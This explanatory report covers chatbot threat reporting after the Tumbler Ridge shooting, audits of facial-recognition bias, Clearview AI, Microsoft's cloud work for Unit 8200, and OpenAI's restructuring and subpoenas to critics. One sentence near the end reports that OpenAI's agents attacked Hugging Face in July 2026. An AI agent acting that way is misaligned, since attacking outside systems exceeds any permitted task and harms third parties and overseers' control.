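Reporting more users to the police harms privacy more than it first appears. If a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack, software that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users would still flag about 10,000 harmless people. Fewer than one flagged user in 100 would be dangerous. Even if reviewers then read every flagged chat, kept all 90 real cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, the police would receive the names of about 500 harmless people.

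Some of those 500 will be writing a thriller, and others will be in a mental crisis, when an unexpected visit from armed officers can be dangerous. People who expect the company to report them may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and some of them have told nobody else. A company under threat of lawsuits has an incentive to report too much, because families can sue if it fails to report someone, while few people will sue over a mistaken report.

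The privacy argument is weaker than usual in Van Rootselaar's case because staff had already read her messages, and the only remaining privacy question was whether the police would see them too. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that she posed a credible threat and recommended telling the police. If that is true, she was among the few users still considered a threat after human review. OpenAI's threshold required danger to be both credible and imminent, but people who plan shootings may talk about them months ahead. A lower threshold for cases that trained reviewers find credible and an outside specialist confirms would catch more of these people without sending the police every violent story.

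In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws by collecting vast amounts of personal information to train early models without valid consent. Their investigation began in 2023. British Columbia's privacy office also wants to know how ChatGPT used the Tumbler Ridge attacker's personal information and whether its responses could have influenced her behaviour. The office asked OpenAI for documents in February 2026 and in September ordered it to produce them. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

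### Who gets to read the chat logs

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026. Thirty more people who were at the school, including pupils and teachers, sued on 2 September. Edelson, who also represents the Raines, leads their case. His clients claim that OpenAI's public relations staff, under chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Eby says that OpenAI walked away from mediation. The province sued later in September, after OpenAI refused to give it the chat logs, and its lawyers argue that "one telephone call" could have prevented the attack.

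OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss all 41 suits. Its lawyers argued, as Character.AI had, that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. California requires therapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, and one plaintiff wanted the court to apply a similar duty. The lawyers replied that neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also called ChatGPT an online service, not a product, a distinction on which the Florida judge had ruled only provisionally. They said that from November 2025 Van Rootselaar's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If so, a call to the police in June 2025 might have told them little about what she would do in February, though it could still have led them to speak to her.

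Neither argument's strength can be judged without the logs, and OpenAI wants the court to keep the full history sealed, arguing that publishing it could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia. The judge will hear that motion on 17 December, together with a request from Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, to unseal the records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

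## Outside findings about technology sold to police and armies

British Columbia's lawyers need a court order to read ChatGPT's conversations with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Face-analysis software was much easier to examine in 2017, because Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold it over the internet to any programmer who opened an account. An outsider could send in a photograph and check whether the answer was right.

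### Photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had used a program that failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, as she later told Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019). She and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, chose a task with a simple answer, in which the software labels a face male or female. None of the three companies had published accuracy figures for this task on standard test sets.

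The public photo collections that researchers used for such tests consisted mostly of light-skinned people, 86% in one collection. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, therefore assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They picked Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because women held many seats there. A dermatologist sorted the faces on a six-point medical scale of skin type, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". The table gives the percentage of faces that each company's software labelled wrongly in spring 2017.

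| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM's software correctly labelled 88% of the faces overall, but it mislabelled about 94 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women and only about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men.

Portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in lighting and pose than the others, so poor photographs could have caused the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose portraits were consistent and included many people of each skin type. There, Microsoft's software made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained their software on few faces like these, but could not confirm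 it because the companies had not disclosed their training photographs.

### The companies that were named and the ones that were not

In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their results in a paper that left out the companies' names. They published the names in February 2018. IBM had a new version ready 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. That August, Buolamwini ran the test again with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto. They used the same photographs, which they had not shared with any company, and tested two more companies, Amazon and a small one called Kairos.

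Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported that all three original companies had improved most on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate for them had fallen from 20.8% to about 1.5%, Megvii's from 34.5% to about 4% and IBM's from 34.7% to about 17%. Kairos and Amazon made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but Kairos mislabelled 22.5% of darker-skinned women and Amazon 31.4%. Amazon's 2018 error rate for darker-skinned women was close to IBM's before IBM was publicly named.

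The comparison has a weakness, since nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they might have been improving too. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that it caused the changes. Each also knew that its competitors were on the same list, and a company that did nothing would have looked worse at the next test.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, much lower than the researchers had found, because it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. It also told reporters that its relationship with Buolamwini had been "very fruitful", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). In response to the finding of unequal accuracy, IBM collected a million images of more varied faces from the photo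 site Flickr and released them for researchers to use. The Flickr users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition database.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon, which sold its Rekognition software to police forces, disputed the second study. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, head of AI at Amazon's cloud business, called the findings misleading. He wrote that labelling a face as male or female is facial analysis, while police use facial recognition, a separate feature that compares one face with many others. He also objected that the researchers had tested a version Amazon had since replaced, and had not said how confident the software had to be for its answer to count. Amazon told police to rely only on matches with a confidence of at least 99%. Its own test on more than 12,000 photographs from six ethnic groups had found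 no significant difference in accuracy.

Wood was right that the two features differ, and *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the headlines. Buolamwini replied that bias matters in any software that analyses faces, that some customers keep using old versions, and that Amazon had not described its test photographs well enough for anyone to check the result.

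Amazon's advice on confidence thresholds offered little protection if customers could ignore it. A search scores each possible match and returns only the faces above a chosen threshold. With a high threshold, police see fewer innocent people but also fewer suspects. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an Amazon customer, told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

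Other tests examined recognition itself. In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 of them, including a disproportionate number of people of colour. The ACLU used the default threshold of 80%, and Amazon again answered that police should set it at 99%. In December 2019 NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, published a test of 189 face-recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. The most accurate algorithms made far fewer errors, and some developed in Asia did not have the gap for Asian faces. NIST did not test Rekognition, which runs only on Amazon's cloud, because it tested software that companies handed over. The results supported Buolamwini's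 general concern but could not settle the dispute about Amazon's product.

Amazon kept selling facial recognition technology to police. In April 2019, 26 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, asked it to stop, according to The Star's *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner* (2019). In May, Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption until it had written rules. Congress passed no such law, and Amazon's shareholders voted down a proposal to restrict sales.

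### Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google

Gebru published *Gender Shades* while working for the research arm of one of the companies it criticised. She later moved to Google, where she helped to lead an AI ethics team. In 2020 she wrote a paper with colleagues and university researchers about the drawbacks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they reproduce from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

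Gebru replied that she wanted to know who had objected and why, and that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave after her holiday. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minority staff in a message to an internal mailing list. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation and was making it effective immediately, because parts of that message were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

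Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that Gebru had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said she had set conditions for staying, which Google declined. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Her version fits the dates better, because she had offered to discuss leaving later but Google ended her employment that day.

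The dispute about the paper is harder to judge. A company may reasonably ask its scientists to cite the other side's work, but colleagues said reviewers often approved papers at equally short notice. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust Gebru's departure had caused, but did not say the company had been wrong to let her go. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with her, and said Mitchell had copied confidential files out of the company.

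The paper came out the following month and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, so Google's intervention probably increased its readership. Gebru founded a research institute with foundation money at the end of 2021 because she wanted to do this kind of work without depending on a technology company.

### What became of the 2020 promises

After Minneapolis police killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests against racism in policing spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face-recognition or face-analysis software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition's face matching, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell such software to US police until there was a federal law governing it. Amazon had known about the researchers' evidence for well over a year, so the protests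 must have influenced it more than the audits did, though the audits gave the companies a respectable reason to act.

Amazon extended its pause in 2021 until further notice. The pause covers face matching in criminal investigations, and the Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI had begun a project with Rekognition to search lawfully obtained images and video. In 2023, IBM won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometric system that would include face matching. IBM said the contract did not break its promise, which concerned general-purpose software and mass surveillance. IBM has a point about the wording, but few readers of its 2020 letter would have expected the contract.

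The pauses did little to reduce police use, since specialist companies supplied much of the market. British forces compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using an algorithm made by the German company Cognitec. The government had the National Physical Laboratory test the algorithm and published the results in December 2025. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, when the person in the picture was not in the database, searches at a low threshold still returned a false match in 5.5% of cases for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

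Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* then reported that forces had known of the bias for more than a year and had successfully lobbied against a more accurate setting because it produced fewer potential suspects. Like the Oregon sheriff's office, they had an operational reason to prefer more matches. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only a week before it commented, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the earlier silence "disappointing". Ministers replied that they had commissioned the test themselves and had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

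Police use of facial recognition was still growing in 2026. In January the British government said it would have 50 vans that scan the faces of passers-by, up from 10. In the United States, immigration agents were pointing phones at people in the street to identify them with an app called Mobile Fortify. The news site 404 Media had exposed the practice from leaked emails.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, had by then built a much larger collection of faces. Kashmir Hill exposed it in The New York Times in January 2020, after a researcher at a nonprofit found the company in documents from a public-records request. It had copied more than three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other websites without asking anyone. An officer could upload a photograph of a stranger and get back other pictures of that person, with links to their sources. More than 600 law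 enforcement agencies had started using the service within a year. Hill asked officers to search for her face, and the company soon telephoned them to ask whether they were talking to journalists, so it could evidently see whom the police were searching for.

Clearview argued that it searched only public pictures, much as Google does, and that it helped solve serious crimes. Police in Indiana told Hill that the app had identified a gunman in 20 minutes. He had no driver's licence and no adult arrest record, so government databases would probably have missed him.

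In May 2020 the ACLU sued Clearview in Illinois on behalf of itself and groups that included survivors of domestic violence and undocumented immigrants. They had standing because Illinois, unlike most states, lets people sue companies that collect their face measurements without consent. Clearview replied that the First Amendment protected its analysis of public photographs, an argument that OpenAI and Character.AI later made about chatbots. In 2021 the judge accepted that the amendment gave the company some protection but let the suit go ahead.

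The settlement of May 2022 bars Clearview from giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. Clearview also agreed not to sell to state and local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The company admitted nothing and said, correctly, that the terms required no change to its business, which by then served only governments. But it had dropped its private customers in 2020 in response to lawsuits. In a separate class action, a federal judge in 2025 approved a settlement that gives people whose faces Clearview collected a claim to 23% of the company's value.

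The settlement left Clearview free to sell to the federal government and to police outside Illinois, and its ban on sales to Illinois police runs out in 2027. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract worth $3.75 million in September 2025, and the border agency agreed to buy access for its intelligence units in early 2026. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined the company, but it has no offices there and they have had trouble collecting.

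### Microsoft's cloud and Unit 8200

Technology sold to armies is harder to examine than technology sold to police, because the customers, contracts and results are mostly secret. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. The documents recorded a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. They also showed that by July 2025 the unit held some 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure, mostly in the Netherlands. The reporters equated this to 200 million hours of audio. Some of the intelligence sources said the system had helped the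 army choose bombing targets in Gaza.

Microsoft said it had not known the unit was storing civilians' calls. Three months earlier, it had announced that a review found no evidence its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see how customers used software on their own computers. After the articles appeared, it hired a law firm to investigate and said that storing calls gathered by mass surveillance would break its terms of service.

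A group of current and former employees had been demanding since 2024 that Microsoft end its contracts with the Israeli military. On 20 August police arrested 18 people at a protest on the company's campus near Seattle. A few days later protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The company dismissed four workers over the protests, saying they had broken its rules and created safety concerns. Staff may not occupy an executive's office, but objections by email had not changed the contract.

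On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Investigators had reviewed Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data, and the records supported parts of the reporting, including the amount of storage in the Netherlands. Smith credited The Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. The company did not end its other work for the Israeli military.

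### Whether buyers simply go elsewhere

The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. An Israeli security official said Microsoft's decision had not damaged the army's capabilities. In October the same three outlets reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids the companies from cutting the government off for breaking their terms of service. If so, neither could do what Microsoft did. A customer that finds no willing Western company may also turn to China or Russia, where outsiders are far less likely to discover how it uses the technology.

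In 2019 Smith warned against refusing governments altogether, saying that a ban on all government use of face recognition "clearly goes too far" and citing its use in looking for missing children. His critics could reply that a refusal is worthwhile even if the customer finds another supplier, because moving 8,000 terabytes takes time and money and other companies learn that such contracts can become public. But nobody has shown that refusing has made Palestinians' calls less likely to be recorded.

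Changing supplier can also be what critics want. A police force whose software misidentifies Black people can fix the problem by buying a better product. The British government chose this remedy in 2025 when it bought a new algorithm, though police still had to test it in operation before relying on it. According to a Home Office *Summary* (2025), the algorithm intended for a new national face-matching service comes from the French company Idemia. Microsoft, Megvii and IBM improved their products to keep customers who might otherwise leave. But a better product makes matters worse if the complaint is that police should not search a billion strangers' faces, or that an army should not record a whole population, and then only a rule that binds the buyer helps.

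It is easier to get such rules adopted by a city than by an army, and police can get around them. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in 2019, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for a theft he did not commit, after software matched his old driver's licence photograph with a shop's security video. The ACLU sued for him, and in 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and accepted a narrower rule than San Francisco's, under which officers may no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. The rule applies whichever company's software they buy.

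## OpenAI's change of corporate form: charities, attorneys general and subpoenas

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit's mission was to benefit all of humanity, but almost nobody had standing to challenge the plan in court. Robert Williams, by contrast, could sue Detroit because its police had arrested him.

### Who can go to court for a charity

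A charity has no owners. Its donors give money for a stated purpose, often with a tax deduction, and the law requires its directors to use its assets for that purpose. They may sell its property, but only for a fair price.

Suppose a food bank owns a warehouse worth $10 million, and its directors sell it for $2 million to a company that one of them runs. The $8 million loss falls on people the food bank would have fed in later years, none of whom can prove that they would have received a particular meal. Courts in most US states won't hear a case from these people, another charity or a neighbour, because otherwise anyone who disliked how a charity spent its money could tie it up in lawsuits. Instead, the state's attorney general sues on the public's behalf. Individual directors can usually sue too, but that doesn't help when they all agreed to the sale. If the attorney general has other priorities,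 outsiders can do little except urge the office to act.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee OpenAI. It incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

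### The plan to end nonprofit control

Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Microsoft, the largest investor, and OpenAI's staff pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

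Under the December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. A public benefit corporation must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, but its board decides how much weight to give them, as Ebrahim (2026) notes. Only shareholders can sue it for neglecting the public. The attorneys general would therefore have lost most of their say over OpenAI. The company argued that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits.

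Critics first disputed the price. Buyers normally pay extra for a stake that gives them control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). By January 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's entire stake under the plan at about $30 billion.

Other critics wanted the nonprofit to keep control, whatever terms it was offered. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, wrote to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general. Twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, also filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Former employees who had signed OpenAI's exit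 agreements would have risked their equity by opposing the company in this way before it abandoned those agreements in 2024.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (15 May 2025) claimed that the April petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. But OpenAI had already conceded the main point ten days earlier, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation.

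OpenAI said it had changed the plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, credited her own and Bonta's "engagement and prompting". She had opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the petition, in response to news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. The attorneys general are the more likely cause of the retreat, because they could sue and the petitioners could not. The petitions probably helped turn a dispute about price into one about control.

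In April 2025, OpenAI also convened a commission of community leaders and asked it how OpenAI's philanthropy could address long-term social problems. OpenAI called the commission's findings independent, but the commission's task did not include the question of who should control the company.

### The agreement of October 2025

The attorneys general announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object to the revised restructuring. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft got about 27%, and other investors and employees held the rest.

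The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation board's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not join that board. The foundation had a year to appoint another director who serves only on the foundation's board. The corporation must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.

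The coalition had asked the attorneys general to preserve the protections of the old structure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares that structure with both later versions. In the table, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| Protection | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Agreement of October 2025 |
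|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes | No | Approves safety decisions and appoints directors |
| Nonprofit decides what happens to AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with, and help, a safer project close to AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the corporation's charter |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

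The coalition called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The foundation's larger stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, replaced its right to all profits above the caps. Nobody outside the company can say which is worth more, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those caps. The foundation's right to more shares depends on the share price rising at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value the company at about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. The coalition worries that this condition gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when its safety committee ought to be cautious.

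The foundation's control is also weaker than it sounds. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Microsoft and the other holders had about 74% of the shares, enough to remove directors without the foundation if nearly all of them agreed. A larger problem is that almost the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because nobody could point to a case in which the nonprofit had imposed its values on the business. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also saw numerous ways for the company to end up in charge.

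The California agreement shows that the state had interests of its own. Before listing the charity's duties, it describes OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its economic impact of over $1 billion a year in California. Its first condition is that both headquarters stay in the state. Bonta did not have to choose between the mission and the jobs, but a governor or attorney general who threatened to block the company would have had to consider both.

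He can enforce the agreement in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone. His promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. The coalitions are not parties to the agreement, so if OpenAI breaks it, they would have to go back to writing letters.

### Musk's lawsuit and what it uncovered

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had a basis for suing that the petitioners lacked. He had given $38 million in its early years, and argued that his gifts and the founders' assurances had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for an agreed purpose. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching that trust and enriching themselves. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust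 and the for-profit structure undone. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control it. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Musk also had a commercial motive, since he had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. This made him a poor representative of the public, but it does not show that his claim was wrong. His lawyer rejected the attorneys general's agreement as "hastily arranged", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), although Jennings had spent more than a year on her review.

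The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had three years to bring his claims, so a suit filed in 2024 had to concern conduct he could not reasonably have known about before 2021. OpenAI had openly created its for-profit arm in 2019. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot". Musk said he would appeal.

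The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Murray and Andhov conclude that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. An attorney general does not have to prove that he relied on a founder's promise, and has no competing company that would cast doubt on his motives.

Musk's lawyers nonetheless obtained documents and testimony that no petitioner could have demanded. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, the evidence showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. One was Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's board, also owned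 shares in Cerebras.

The report card calls this "self-dealing". A stake in a supplier does not prove that OpenAI overpaid, and a fast-growing AI company will struggle to find chip and energy firms without Silicon Valley investors. But directors without a stake need to examine such contracts, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation in May, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Both were following up on matters raised by a lawsuit that failed because of its timing.

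### The subpoenas to nonprofits

The same lawsuit allowed OpenAI to subpoena its critics. In a US civil case, each side may subpoena people outside the case, and a lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking the judge. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, which helped to lead the April petition, and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation.

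A sheriff's deputy delivered one of OpenAI's subpoenas to Nathan Calvin at home on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, which then had three full-time employees. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was campaigning for SB 53, the California law on frontier models, which the legislature was still debating. The blogger thezvi, a severe critic of OpenAI, reprinted all nine of the subpoena's requests in *OpenAI #15*.

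Several requests concerned Musk, his companies, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. OpenAI also made much broader requests, for the names of all Encode's funders, the amount and date of each contribution, everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and all the group's documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin says this covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

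Tyler Johnston received a similar subpoena in Oklahoma. He runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog that had organised an open letter about the restructuring. He said that complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He also told reporters that the subpoena had made it difficult to get insurance, which a small group needs to pay for lawyers if it is sued. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

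Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He argued that Encode had quickly taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI without fully disclosing its funding. He said subpoenas are routine when an organisation involves itself in a lawsuit, and that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that the deputy was working as an ordinary process server, and that the law firm's vendor had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

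The suspicion had some basis. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million a decade earlier, and a company may ask whether a competitor is behind a campaign against it. That justifies the questions about Musk, but not requests for every donor or every message about a bill. Calvin says he could easily have answered the questions about Musk, because Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. OpenAI could also have sought evidence of Musk's donations from Musk, who was already a party to the case. Kwon's argument about organisations that involve themselves in litigation fitted The Midas Project poorly, because it had not joined the lawsuit.

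Some OpenAI staff objected. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking out. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he accepted the company's concern about Musk but warned against tactics that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

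Encode's lawyers objected to the demand and, Calvin says, OpenAI never replied. Kwon said that Encode's counsel had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. OpenAI apparently let the matter drop, so Encode did not have to hand over its messages, and no judge decided whether the company was entitled to them. SB 53 became law, and Encode remained in the coalition monitoring the restructuring. Even so, the critics needed time and legal help to deal with the subpoenas in the weeks before the attorneys general decided.

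### A year under the agreement

Calvin and four others signed Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of OpenAI's compliance. The review checked 20 commitments that September and rated five as met and three as possibly broken. It presumed another eight were met because nothing public suggested otherwise. The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is among the documents the public cannot read, although California's attorney general is entitled to a copy.

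Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best evidence that the committee uses its power. He said that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. But the review found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was "a grantmaking organization" and that the corporation "ensures safety". This description is odd because the foundation's committee can stop the corporation's releases.

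Outsiders do not know what the committee was told before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The review argues that the company ignored warnings, and that this calls into question whether it put the mission first. It also found that OpenAI's framework for deciding whether a model is safe to release had not been updated since April 2025. OpenAI had promised to revise the framework before any model reached the "critical" level, but it rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber abilities before doing so.

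On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's centre for testing AI. The OpenAI Foundation says he sits on the safety committee and attends the corporation's board as an observer without a vote. His appointment met the requirement for another foundation-only director about seven weeks before the deadline. The report card calls the timing a public relations move during an uproar over safety. That may be right, but Christiano also has expertise relevant to overseeing the company, which the September review had called for. Nine of the 11 directors, all except him and Kolter, still serve on both boards. Two of those nine, who joined in July, run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

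The report card's charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the word "safely" disappeared around the time of the restructuring. That word came from OpenAI's summary of its mission in tax filings. The agreement binds OpenAI to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring did not change, and the coalition's own review rated that commitment as met.

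OpenAI describes the restructuring as a success. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the new structure had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and that OpenAI was better for the changes the attorneys general had sought. His *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) focused on how the foundation had begun to use its money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives that figure for the end of 2025 and reports that the foundation gave away about $41 million that year. The corporation could also use its first public report on the mission, due around the end of October 2026, to answer the critics' questions about oversight.

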